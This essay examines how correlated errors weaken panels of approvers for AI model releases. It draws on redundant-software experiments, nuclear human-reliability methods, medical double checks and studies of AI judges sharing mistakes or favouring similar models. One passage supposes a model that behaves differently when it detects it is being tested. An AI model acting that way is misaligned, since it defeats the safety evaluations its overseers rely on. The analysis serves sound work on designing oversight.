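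This example illustrates a general tension that Dietrich and Spiekermann describe between independence and competence. Each approver catches about 90% of all unsafe models, which looks competent, but their errors are correlated. Dividing the models by what the report shows makes the errors independent within each group, but each approver then catches 95% of the unsafe models in one group and none in the other. Condorcet's theorem requires voters to be both independent and competent, and no grouping of these cases meets both conditions.

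### Shared difficulty

Separate evidence does not guarantee independent errors either, because some hazards are harder to recognise than others. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) worked this out for *N-version programming*, in which several teams write programs to the same specification and a computer runs them all and takes the majority answer. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* showed that, contrary to engineers' hopes, separately written programs generally do not fail independently, even if the teams never communicate.

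Applied to approvers, their model works like the beta-binomial model, except that difficulty can follow any distribution. A hazard's difficulty *θ* is the share of all the people who might serve as approvers who would miss it. Two people chosen independently at random both miss a given hazard with probability *θ*², so the probability that they both miss a hazard chosen at random is the average of *θ*² over all hazards. Because a variance is the average of the squares minus the square of the average,

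P(both miss) = p² + Var(θ),

where *p* is the average difficulty and therefore one approver's error rate. The variance can't be negative, and it is zero only if every hazard is equally hard. In every other case, two approvers miss the same hazard more often than independence predicts.

Suppose that 90% of hazards are easy and 10% are hard, and that each approver has a 2% chance of missing an easy one and an 82% chance of missing a hard one. One approver misses 10% of hazards overall. Two approvers both miss 6.8%, compared with 1% if their errors were independent, because 82% of the hazards that get past the first approver are hard. A third approver only reduces the share that all of them miss to 5.5%. These numbers are illustrative, as are any below without a source.

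Training approvers on the easy hazards would barely reduce this pair's rate of joint failures. If they never missed an easy hazard, the rate would fall only from 6.8% to 6.7%. If they missed the hard ones half as often, it would fall to 1.7%. The one-report case follows the same formula, with a difficulty of 1 for hazards missing from the report and 0.05 for the rest.

Failures can be strongly dependent even when they are rare. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's numerical examples, about 99% of inputs cause no program to fail, and even the hardest inputs cause only 10% of programs to fail. The average program fails on two inputs in ten thousand. A majority vote among five programs makes failures about a hundred times rarer, but it would make them more than a hundred thousand times rarer if the programs failed independently. Bringing the failure rate below one in a billion takes seventeen programs,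 rather than the five that would be enough if failures were independent.

Some hazards may be so hard to spot that most people would miss them. For those hazards, a larger panel that decides by majority vote does worse than a single approver, as Condorcet showed for voters who are each right less than half the time.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

In 1986, the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson published a direct test of the independence assumption, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers told them not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson then ran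 all 27 programs on the same million randomly generated inputs and compared the answers with those of a reference program that had already undergone several million tests.

The programs were very reliable, with six never failing and the worst failing on fewer than 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If failures were independent, the programs' individual failure rates would predict only about 126 such inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% level, with a test statistic of 100.51 against a threshold of 2.33.

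The mistakes they describe come from gaps in knowledge that several people shared. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true in pure mathematics but can fail when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one programmer allowed for an angle of zero but forgot 180 degrees when checking whether three points lie on a straight line. The preliminary analysis found that every shared fault affected programs from both universities, so these faults did not come from one lecturer or one campus. When Knight and Leveson asked the programmers which parts of the task were hardest, their answers were surprisingly similar, which is consistent with shared difficulty.

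Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a pioneer of N-version programming, and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph strongly criticized the experiment. They objected that the programs were small, the programmers were students, and the development and testing had been too casual. Avizienis and Lyu also pointed to their own study of six flight-control programs, in which only one pair was identical among the 82 faults the programmers removed before acceptance.

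Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answer that counting identical faults does not test independence, because different faults in different parts of two programs can make both fail on the same input. The UCLA researchers had not published the data needed to check for this. Knight and Leveson also note that all the university experiments used students. One of their own programmers had more than ten years of professional experience but made mistakes whose effects coincided with those of a student with none. Their best evidence is a NASA-led experiment with twenty programs, developed by a method closely related to the one at UCLA. The group that analysed it, which included Kelly, also rejected independence.

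The reply is convincing that the failures were not independent, but the size of the correlation could still depend on the task and the programmers. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the problem they had studied and did not claim that redundancy was useless. Their reply gives an average failure rate of about 700 per million inputs for single programs and 40 per million for groups of three under majority voting. If failures had been independent, the rate for groups of three would have been only about one per million. Voting therefore made failures about 17 times rarer, but it would have made them more than 600 times rarer if they had been independent. These are averages, and Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, point out that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

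Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of the students. They used the same specification and ran the 48 programs that passed the acceptance tests on a million inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Knight and Leveson had found no sign that ambiguity in the specification caused their shared faults, but Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared faults in their own programs to hard or ambiguous parts of it. Approvers could likewise make the same mistake if the release criteria are unclear and they all misread them in the same way.

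### Shared training and methods

Eckhardt and Lee's model draws everyone from one population, so the same hazards are hard for all of them. But what people find hard depends partly on their training and methods. A biologist and a security engineer may miss equally many hazards overall but different ones. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to cover this. If one approver uses method A and the other method B, each hazard has two difficulties, *θ*A and *θ*B, and

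P(both miss) = pA·pB + Cov(θA, θB).

The covariance is positive if the two methods tend to miss the same hazards, negative if each tends to miss what the other catches, and zero if there is neither tendency. When it is negative, two approvers do better than they would if their errors were independent.

Suppose that half of all hazards are biological and half are cyber hazards, and that method A misses 2% of the biological ones and 18% of the cyber ones. An approver who uses it misses 10% overall. The benefit of a second approver who also misses 10% depends on which ones:

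| Second approver misses | Both miss |
|---|---|
| 2% of biological, 18% of cyber hazards (same method) | 1.64% |
| 10% of each | 1.00% |
| 18% of biological, 2% of cyber hazards | 0.36% |

Even if the covariance is positive, mixing methods helps on average when all approvers must say yes. For any hazard, *θ*A·*θ*B is at most the average of *θ*A² and *θ*B², so a mixed pair fails together no more often than the average of a pair using only A and a pair using only B. But if B is much weaker than A, the mixed pair can fail together more often than two approvers who both use A. Mixing methods is even less certain to help under majority voting. According to Littlewood and colleagues, three different methods can do worse than one method used three times under a 2-of-3 rule, even if all the methods have the same average error rate.

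Littlewood and colleagues also doubt that anyone could justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application, and suggest it may be little more than a mathematical curiosity. Littlewood and Miller estimated a positive correlation between the two universities' programs in Knight and Leveson's data. They found a negative one in another experiment, where researchers had planted errors in programs, but Littlewood and colleagues call that case contrived. A company that hires a second approver with a different background can reasonably hope for less correlation, but it can't assume that none remains. To find out, it would need to know which hazards each approver misses, which is much harder to learn than how often each one errs.

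Researchers can measure the effect of shared training by having the same AI model or different models write code for the same tasks. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested twelve language models on 224 programming problems. In simulated majority votes, groups of three programs achieved 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and groups of five achieved 44%. When all the programs came from the same model, the figure fell below 30%. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the instructions.

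Some of the shortfall from 100% probably comes from shared difficulty, because the independence benchmark treats all tests of a given problem as equally hard. The gap between same-model and mixed groups is better evidence about shared training, since hard tests affect both kinds of group. But different models may share much of their training data, so mixing them may remove only part of the effect of shared training.

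### When approvers see or discuss each other's judgments

Direct contact can add to the correlation from common causes. If approvers sign one after another, a later one may take an earlier signature as evidence that the model is safe, or read the file less carefully because a respected colleague has already approved it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a classical model in which each voter copies an "opinion leader" with some probability. Suppose the second of two approvers copies the first's decision 30% of the time and otherwise judges independently, and each alone would pass 10% of unsafe models. Then 3.7% of unsafe models get both approvals, the same as with an error correlation of 0.3. The second approver's own error rate is still 10%, so the copying would not show up in a record of how often each approver is wrong.

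A company can prevent this kind of copying by having approvers record their decisions before they see anyone else's. But the approvers would still rely on the same report, and if it is based on a flawed test, they can make the same mistake as easily as if they had seen each other's decisions.

Discussion is harder to judge because it can spread both information and mistakes. Dietrich and Spiekermann describe it as the sharing of sources. If only one approver knows about a suspicious test result and tells the others, they can all take it into account. Each judgment then rests on more information, but more of that information is shared, so the judgments become more alike. In Dietrich and List's model, the discussion becomes part of the shared evidence, and a persuasive but wrong explanation can mislead the whole panel just as a flawed test can.

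The approval rule influences which of these effects matters more. Suppose one of three approvers has recognised a hazard and the other two have not. Under a 2-of-3 rule, the model will be released unless that approver persuades a colleague, so discussion may prevent a false approval. If approval must be unanimous, the one refusal already blocks release, and discussion can cause a false approval if the other two persuade the dissenter to approve. But discussion can also help a unanimous panel when no one has recognised the hazard alone. One approver may have noticed that the model behaves differently when it detects a test, and another that the dangerous-capability tests were easy to recognise as tests. Either observation alone might not justify a refusal, but together they cast doubt on the test results.

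## How correlated are human double checks and redundant safety systems?

Safety engineers commonly assume an error correlation of 0.1 or less between two redundant machines, and up to 0.5 between two people who check the same routine work. The figures for machines are based partly on failure records, but most of the figures for people are conventions that experts chose because they gave believable answers.

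### How often a checker misses someone else's mistake

Human reliability analysis estimates how often people make mistakes in tasks such as opening valves or calibrating instruments, so that the risk assessment of a whole plant can include those mistakes. Swain and Guttmann (1980) set out one of its most widely used methods, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), in their draft *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The draft includes estimates of how often a checker misses someone else's error.

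| Kind of check | Errors missed |
|---|---|
| Routine check with a checklist or written procedure | 10% |
| Routine check without written materials | 20% |
| One-off check, such as a supervisor watching a novice | 5% |
| Hands-on check in which the checker takes measurements | 1% |

These are the second person's error rates when the first has already erred, so they include any correlation between the two. A checker who misses 10% of errors reduces the number of errors tenfold.

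Swain and Guttmann had no objective data on checkers in nuclear plants. They took the 10% chance that a checker misses an error from an earlier reactor safety study. They halved it for one-off checks, because an unusual request makes people more alert, and doubled it for checks without paperwork. They gave a plausible range of 5% to 50% for the 10% figure. Their main evidence was their own experience in weapons production and studies of factory inspectors, who found 30% to 90% of defects.

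The factory inspectors did worst when 1% or fewer of the items were defective, when they took no part in making the product, and when they had to watch for several types of defect at once. An approver who reads a long report about many possible hazards, few of which are ever present, works under much the same conditions.

The table covers only checks that people actually carry out. Swain and Guttmann estimated that workers use a checklist properly, ticking off each step before starting the next, about half the time. Some reviewers of the draft thought this estimate was too optimistic.

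They also describe an assembly plant where an inspector had to watch a worker tighten a bolt. The inspector was supposed to look up the correct torque in separate instructions and then watch the meter on the wrench. In practice, the worker called over a friend, who asked what the torque should be. The worker told him and applied the wrench while looking at the friend instead of the meter, and the friend said it was fine. Done properly, this check would have caught about 90% of wrong settings. An analyst who assumed it was done properly would have underestimated the failure rate by a factor of ten.

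Supervisors can add just as little protection. If an operator forgets an instruction to reopen a valve, Swain and Guttmann estimate a 90% chance that the supervisor who gave the instruction will believe the valve is open. Operators carry out such instructions so reliably that supervisors seldom check. The handbook therefore gives the supervisor no credit for catching this error, even though a paper record might show that two people confirmed the valve was open.

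Some managers worry that people become careless when they know someone will check their work. Swain and Guttmann knew of no case, in the kind of work they covered, where this effect was large enough to cancel the benefit of the checker. If the checker misses 10% of errors, the operator would have to make ten times as many errors to cancel that benefit. A second or third checker contributes much less, so a smaller increase in errors could cancel the benefit of adding one.

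### What a second and third checker add

For routine tasks, the handbook assumes that a second checker misses half of the errors that got past the first, and that any further checkers catch none. Later checkers expect to find nothing and may regard the job as make-work. If an operator makes a mistake in 0.3% of steps, the handbook's usual figure, one checker reduces the error rate to 0.03% and a second reduces it to 0.015%.

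In an experiment described by Swain and Guttmann, experienced inspectors in an electronics plant found 45% of the defects in the first inspection, about 15% more in each of the next two, and essentially nothing new after the sixth.

If each inspection alone would have found 45% of the defects, and the misses were independent, two inspections would have left 30% undiscovered and three would have left 17%. The real inspections left about 40% and 25%. The result for two inspections implies an error correlation of about 0.4. Inspectors found nothing after the sixth round, which suggests that some defects were invisible to all of them. If so, more inspections could not reduce the share of missed defects below a certain level, as in the common-cause mixture.

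Swain and Guttmann warned against applying these results directly to nuclear plants. The inspectors knew they were in an experiment and treated it as a challenge, whereas a second or third checker in ordinary work has little motivation. A single inspection also missed more than half the defects, so the correlation is a poor guide to tasks where misses are rare.

### THERP's five levels of dependence

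For cases without data, Swain and Guttmann offer five levels of dependence. The analyst starts with *N*, the second person's normal error rate, and picks a level. A formula then gives the probability that the second person errs after the first has erred. The last two columns show how much the second person reduces errors if both people have the same error rate.

| Level | Second person's error rate after a first error | Error correlation ρ | Reduction at N = 10% | Reduction at N = 1% |
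|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0 | 10 times | 100 times |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 0.05 | 6.9 times | 17 times |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 0.14 | 4.4 times | 6.6 times |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | None | None |

The correlations follow from the formula for two equally reliable approvers, in which the second errs with probability *p* + *ρ*(1 − *p*) if the first has erred. The expression for low dependence, (1 + 19*N*)/20, equals *N* + 0.05(1 − *N*), so *ρ* is 0.05. Likewise, *ρ* is one seventh for moderate dependence and one half for high dependence.

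This works only when both people have the same error rate. If the rates differ, the THERP formulas can give different answers depending on who goes first. In an example from the handbook, one task has an error rate of 1% and the other 0.1%, with high dependence between them. The probability of failing both is 0.5% if the less reliable task comes first and 0.05% if it comes second. The order should not matter for two approvers who read the same file separately.

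Swain and Guttmann chose values for the three middle levels of dependence by judging whether the resulting probabilities were realistic. They first considered a logarithmic scale, but under low dependence it gave a 0.004% probability that someone would fail two tasks with error rates of 0.3% each, which they thought unrealistically low. They then tried roughly equal steps of 25%, 50% and 75% of the distance between independence and certain failure, but the jump from zero to low dependence was much too large. They settled on 5%, 15% and 50%, called these "interim values", and doubted that anyone would ever fully solve the problem.

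Analysts also have to use judgment when choosing a level of dependence. The handbook advises them to assume more dependence when two actions are close together in time and place, and when two people are similar in status, training and responsibility. If they are unsure between two levels, it advises choosing the higher one. According to the handbook, complete independence between human actions is unusual, and complete dependence between two people is slightly less unusual.

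The same pair of checks can be nearly independent for one kind of error and fully dependent for another. Swain and Guttmann illustrate this with a tax return. Someone who adds a column of figures twice in a row, the same way each time, will probably repeat any mistake. Adding from the bottom up the second time helps, and waiting a day makes the second sum almost independent of the first. But waiting does little for a misread ambiguous instruction, because the person is likely to misread it again. And if the taxpayer gives an accountant false but believable expenses, careful arithmetic won't correct them. Similarly, an outside auditor who recalculates the averages in a safety report but accepts its raw test results won't correct errors in those results.

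### Attempts to replace the convention

Analysts still use the THERP formulas more than forty years later. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, object that the ratios behind them had no supporting data, and that the handbook itself recommended revising them. They propose to estimate the degree of dependence from experiments. If *c* is the share of trials in which the second action fails after the first has failed, and *k* is the second action's normal failure rate, the degree of dependence is

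a = (c − k)/(1 − k).

This is the THERP formula solved for the weight that Swain and Guttmann set by judgment. The weight can take any value from 0% to 100%, so analysts would no longer have to choose among five levels.

Yang and Park tried the method on student operators who started up a simulated nuclear reactor. For eight pairs of actions, the estimates ranged from about 20% to 100%, mostly well above THERP's moderate level. But each estimate comes from 12 to 16 trials, and both actions failed in only one or two of them. All eight pairs had failed together at least once, and a pair that never did would have given an estimate of zero.

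The results also depend heavily on *k*. Yang and Park set it at 0.1%, a standard value from another method, because they thought the failure rates in the experiment might already include the effects of earlier mistakes. The students failed far more often than that. In one pair of actions, the second failed in 53% of the trials in which the first had failed, which gives a dependence of 53% when *k* is 0.1%. But the second action failed in about a third of all trials, and setting *k* to that rate lowers the dependence to 30%.

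The same student performed both actions in each pair, so even a precise estimate would not show how often two people make the same mistake. Yang and Park describe the analysis as preliminary and are collecting more data. For now, their work supports testing the old ratios more strongly than it supports any particular new value.

SPAR-H, a simpler method that borrows THERP's levels, attributes dependence between errors to a mistaken understanding of the situation that persists from one action to the next. Whaley and Kelly (2012), in *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H*, distinguish this from a slip. An operator who has misdiagnosed the situation is probably more likely to make another error afterwards, but one who understands it and presses the wrong button is not.

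On this account, new information breaks the dependence, provided that people do not explain it away. A new person does not necessarily break it, because, as Whaley and Kelly point out, a shared organisational culture can carry the same mistake across crews and long periods of time. In their example, a reactor lost about 2,000 gallons of coolant during a shutdown. If the operators had not believed that the level was falling, the pumps would eventually have begun to fail and set off alarms. Whaley and Kelly judge that these alarms would have forced the operators to reconsider, and therefore treat the next action as independent of the first misdiagnosis.

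SPAR-H's rule for repeated checks is milder than THERP's. It assumes at least moderate dependence for a second checker and at least high dependence for a third or fourth, though analysts may assume less if they can justify it. If a checker normally misses 10% of errors, a second checker misses 23% of those that got past the first under moderate dependence, and 55% under high dependence. Two established methods can differ by more than a factor of two in the miss rate they assign to the same check, and neither has measurements that show which is right.

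### The beta factor for redundant machines

Redundant equipment has the same problem. A plant may have two pumps so that one can take over if the other fails, but a design flaw or a maintenance error can disable both, which engineers call a *common-cause failure*. Kelly and Hemphill (1988), in *Estimation Techniques for Common Cause Failure Events*, report that such failures are the main reason redundant systems in nuclear plants are unavailable.

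The *beta factor*, written *β*, is the share of a unit's failures that come from common causes. The simplest model assumes that a common cause always disables every unit. This model is almost the same as the common-cause mixture, with *β* in place of *λ*. When failures are rare, the correlation between two units' failures is very close to *β*.

Suppose each unit fails on one demand in a hundred and *β* is 5%. Two units then fail together on 0.059% of demands, compared with 0.01% if failures were independent. As in the mixture, further units barely help. A third reduces the rate of joint failure only to 0.050%.

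Many industries take their beta factors from IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems. *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, by Rausand and Lundteigen, describes the standard's checklist of 37 questions about matters such as physical separation, diversity of design and staff training. The answers give a *β* between 0.5% and 5% for the electronics that process signals, and between 1% and 10% for sensors and for final elements such as valves. An older checklist, which Humphreys proposed in 1987, gives values from 0.1% for the best systems to 30% for the worst.

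These values are set by standards, not measured. Rausand and Lundteigen report criticism that many of the questions in IEC 61508 are ambiguous even to designers, and that the scores seem somewhat arbitrary and are unexplained. A company can also improve its practice on one or a few questions without changing its *β*, which weakens its incentive to improve.

Field data suggest that commonly used beta factors can be too low. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) reports beta factors from a Norwegian petroleum industry research project that reviewed some 12,000 maintenance notifications from six onshore and offshore facilities. These beta factors, derived from operating experience, were higher than those in many other data sources.

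### Why later models replaced it

A beta factor that is too low for two units can still overstate the risk for four. The beta factor sets how often common-cause failures occur, but the model also assumes that each one disables every unit. In reality, a bad repair may affect only two of four pumps.

Kelly and Hemphill tested the method on simulated failures, where they could compare each estimate with the true probability, because real multiple failures were too rare to show which method was best. They concluded that the beta factor was valid for two units and adequate for three, but increasingly overestimated joint failures as the number of units grew, in some cases by several orders of magnitude. Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat reviewed twenty versions of the model in *A Systematic Review of β-factor Models in the Quantification of Common Cause*. They also found that the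 original model suits systems with two units but predicts lower reliability than engineers have observed in systems with more.

The *multiple Greek letter* model corrects this by adding a parameter for each further unit. *β* is the probability that a failure involves at least one other unit, *γ* the probability that a failure shared by two involves a third, and *δ* the probability that it then involves a fourth. If *β* is 5% and the other two are 30% each, all four units fail together at 0.45% of the rate at which a single unit fails. The beta-factor model would put this at 5%, eleven times as high. (These values are again illustrative.)

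The *binomial failure rate* model describes the causes instead. It assumes that shocks occasionally hit the whole system, and that each unit independently fails or survives a shock with the same probability. Researchers found that this underestimated how often all the units failed together, so they added a second type of shock that always disables every unit. Kelly and Hemphill found the model best for extremely small probabilities, but warned that it could underestimate the risk if real failures did not fit its assumptions.

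The beta factor stayed in use partly because it errs on the side of caution and partly because it needs only one number, which experts can guess if they have no data. Risk assessments for US nuclear plants now mostly use the multiple Greek letter model or the *alpha-factor* model instead (Ma, *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors*). The alpha-factor model estimates what share of failure events involve exactly one unit, two units and so on. Both models need far more data than the beta factor does. Idaho National Laboratory maintains a database of common-cause failures for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and Ma and Kvarfordt (2022) used its data through 2020 to estimate the parameters in *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update*. Analysts at the laboratory have since found that the values can differ drastically between types of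 component, such as pumps and generators.

The right model for a panel of approvers depends on what they share. The beta factor's pessimistic assumption, that a shared cause defeats every check, fits when all the approvers rely on a report that omits a hazard. If only three of four approvers studied at the same university, a gap in its teaching is more like a bad repair to three of four pumps.

### Double checks in medicine

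In many breast-screening programmes, two readers examine each mammogram, and a nurse may ask a colleague to confirm the dose before giving a high-risk drug. If the nurse asks "ten milligrams, right?", the colleague may only confirm that the syringe holds ten milligrams, without checking that this is the right dose. For the check to be independent, the colleague must work out the dose from the prescription and the patient's weight before hearing the nurse's answer. Even then, both will get the dose wrong if the recorded weight is wrong.

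The number of extra cancers that a second reader finds on mammograms can mislead people about how many remain undetected. Suppose that 100 cancers are visible on a set of mammograms and that each of two readers finds 80. They both find the same 70, each finds 10 that the other misses, and they both miss the last 10. The second reader catches half of the 20 cancers that the first missed, but would have caught 80% of them if their misses were independent. The error correlation in this example is about 0.38.

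At the time, the screening programme would know about only the 90 cancers the readers found, not the 10 they missed. An analyst who assumed the readers were independent could estimate the number missed by multiplying the 10 cancers that only the first reader found by the 10 that only the second found, then dividing by the 70 that both found. This gives 1.4, a seventh of the true number. Diagnoses made before the next screening would not give a simple correction, because they would include only some of the missed cancers, along with others that had not been visible on the mammogram.

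An AI company that counts the problems only its second reviewer found would face the same difficulty.

### What correlation to assume for approvers

The values for machines are probably too low for people who review the same evidence. Two pumps often fail because of separate wear or damage, which has no close equivalent when two approvers read the same report. THERP's moderate and high levels, with correlations of 0.14 and 0.5, are a more plausible range for routine review, and the electronics experiment's correlation of about 0.4 falls within it. For correlations in that range, adding a second approver cuts false approvals by a factor of 1.8 to 4.4 if each approver passes 10% of unsafe models, and by a factor of 2.0 to 6.6 if each passes 1%.

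Even this range may be too optimistic for AI releases. Its sources cover familiar tasks in which the correct torque or valve position is known and someone can usually discover an error later. An approver of a new model may have to judge a hazard that nobody has seen before. Misjudging it would be an error of understanding, which Whaley and Kelly consider more likely than a slip of attention to recur from one person to the next.

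A company can't easily replace the range with its own measurements either. Nuclear engineers pool failure data from many similar components over many years, and still have too few cases of several components failing together to estimate some parameters well. A developer that releases a few models a year, each different from the last, would have far fewer cases. It could plant known hazards in test reports and count how often two approvers both miss them, but that would measure the correlation only for hazards it already knows how to describe.

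## Do AI reviewers from different developers make different mistakes?

AI models from different developers make many of the same mistakes. In one panel of nine models from seven developers, the average error correlation was 0.39, so the nine votes carried about as much information as two independent ones.

Researchers and developers already use models as *AI judges*, which grade the work of other models. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) reports that these judges now rank models, select training data and support decisions about model development. *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents* (2026) mentions an OpenAI plugin that lets Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, request code reviews from OpenAI's Codex. A company could also have several models grade its safety tests and count each verdict as a separate approval. Those approvals may not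 be independent, even if the models were built by different developers and do not communicate. *ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) points out that models learn from overlapping text, and it describes correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between AI judges as typical.

### Nine judges worth two votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) used nine models as judges and gave them three sets of 1,000 language questions. 100 people had already answered each question. In the main set, MNLI, a judge reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. A judge was wrong if it disagreed with the most common human answer. Kohli added a fourth set, RewardBench, in which judges choose the better of two responses and the right choice is fixed in advance.

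| Question set | Error correlation | Effective votes | Panel majority correct | Best single judge correct | Prediction for independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.39 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 0.35 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.33 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 0.44 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel barely beat its best member on MNLI and did worse than its best member on the other three sets. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026), a preregistered study comparing AI verdicts with human votes on pairs of responses, also found that a majority vote of five judges did not beat the best single judge.

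On MNLI, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. The judges answered 319 questions unanimously and were right on 90.9% of those. With independent errors, unanimous answers would have been right about 99.98% of the time.

The beta-binomial model, in which judges are more likely to err on some questions than on others, fits these results closely. With the judges' average error rate of 32.5% and a correlation of 0.39, it predicts that all nine will be wrong on 4.7% of questions and all nine right on 28.8%. The actual figures were 5.1% and 29.0%. The common-cause mixture predicts that all nine will be wrong on 12.7%. Having all nine judges wrong was about six times rarer than having a single judge wrong, which is a real benefit. If their errors had been independent, it would have been about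 8,000 times rarer.

### How much of the overlap is shared difficulty?

Kohli's prediction of 94% allows for some questions being harder for everyone. Kohli sorted the questions into three equal groups by how much the 100 people had disagreed, then measured how often each judge gave each possible answer in each group, separately for each correct answer. A simulation then drew every judge's vote separately from these frequencies, 10,000 times per question. The simulated judges had the same weaknesses as the real ones and found the same groups of questions hard, but nothing else linked their errors.

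Difficulty measured this way explained only 6.8% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy it would have if errors were independent. Using ten groups instead of three raised the figure to 13.5%.

However, disagreement among people shows what is hard for people. Most models may still get wrong a question that nearly everyone answers correctly, and Kohli's simulation would count the resulting overlap as unexplained. The close fit of the beta-binomial is consistent with this. Kohli's result therefore shows that models share errors that human disagreement does not predict, but difficulty may still be an important cause of those errors. The distinction may not matter much to a company, because a hazard that is hard for all models can get past every AI reviewer whatever the reason.

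Kohli's data on human answers support adding a different kind of reviewer. Ten human answers drawn at random for each question were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, about twice as many as the nine models provided.

Some shared errors may arise because the "right" answer is debatable, but this cannot explain all of the correlation. Of the 51 questions that all nine judges got wrong, 36 came from the third of questions on which people disagreed most, and on average 35% of people had given the panel's answer, so some of these errors may be reasonable minority readings. But the correlation was even higher on RewardBench, where the answers do not depend on a poll.

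### Better voting rules and different prompts

Kohli tried to recover the lost accuracy by combining the votes differently. One method, known as Dawid-Skene, estimates each judge's error rates from patterns of agreement, without knowing the right answers. It closed 10.5% of the gap on AlphaNLI but made the panel slightly worse on MNLI. Giving more accurate judges more weight raised accuracy on MNLI by only 0.2 points. A third method chose weights that minimise correlated error, much as an investor spreads money across shares that do not fall together. It closed 20.6% of the gap on RewardBench but reduced accuracy on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 86.2%. In all three sets where the best single judge had beaten the simple majority, it also beat every one of these methods. (Finding the best judge also requires questions with known answers.)

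Rewording the instructions or adding randomness to the models' answers barely changed the correlation on MNLI. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation from 0.39 to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

Choosing models from different developers lowered the correlation only a little. The two pairs of models from the same developer had correlations of about 0.44 on MNLI, compared with an average of 0.39 for pairs from different developers. The most correlated pair, at 0.60, was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Kohli kept only the best model from each developer, the remaining seven were worth 1.93 independent votes, less than the original nine models were worth.

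### Are more accurate models more alike?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models on multiple-choice tests and a task that involved rating job applicants. When two models on the Helm leaderboard, which covered 71 models, were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

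This measure differs from the error correlation *ρ*, which ignores whether two wrong answers match. Two approvers who both wrongly say yes have always given the same wrong answer, so Kim and colleagues' percentages do not translate directly into a rate of false approvals. They do offer evidence about why models fail together, though. Two models can fail a hard question by giving different wrong answers, so frequent agreement on the same wrong answer suggests that they share a misconception or that the same wrong option misleads them both.

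Models from the same company agreed on more wrong answers, and so did models with similar accuracy-related traits, such as size. Accurate models also agreed more with each other when they came from different companies. On Helm, an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy went with 5.5 points more agreement, compared with 2.2 points for sharing a company. On Hugging Face, sharing a company had the larger association, at 6.6 points compared with 1.4 for accuracy.

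Faulty test questions could explain part of the link with accuracy. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 models on a test of more than 12,000 questions and found seven questions on which at least 36 models chose the same wrong answer. It attributes such agreement to flaws in the test. Better models make fewer real mistakes, so a larger share of the answers marked wrong come from questions with a wrong answer key. Good models will agree on those questions because their answers are actually correct.

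### Judges that err like the model they grade

A reviewer can also share mistakes with the model under review. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied this problem in *AI oversight*, their term for using models to evaluate or train other models. They measured the similarity of two models as

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement)/(1 − expected agreement).

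Observed agreement is the probability that the two models choose the same option, based on the probabilities each assigns to the options. Expected agreement is how often independent models with the same accuracy would agree. A value of 0 means the models agree no more than their accuracy alone would predict.

Nine judges then graded written answers from 39 models without an answer key. Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, even after Goel and colleagues allowed for the models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). The likely reason is that a judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would have given the same answer itself.

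Awuni and colleagues isolated the effect of a shared developer by comparing how judges from four model families rated the same candidates. No judge graded its own answers, but judges still gave models from their own family 6.7 percentage points more support than other judges did. Compared with a panel that represented all four families equally, changing which families were on the panel altered 18.5% of the outcomes. A company that uses one of its existing models to review a new one should therefore expect some leniency.

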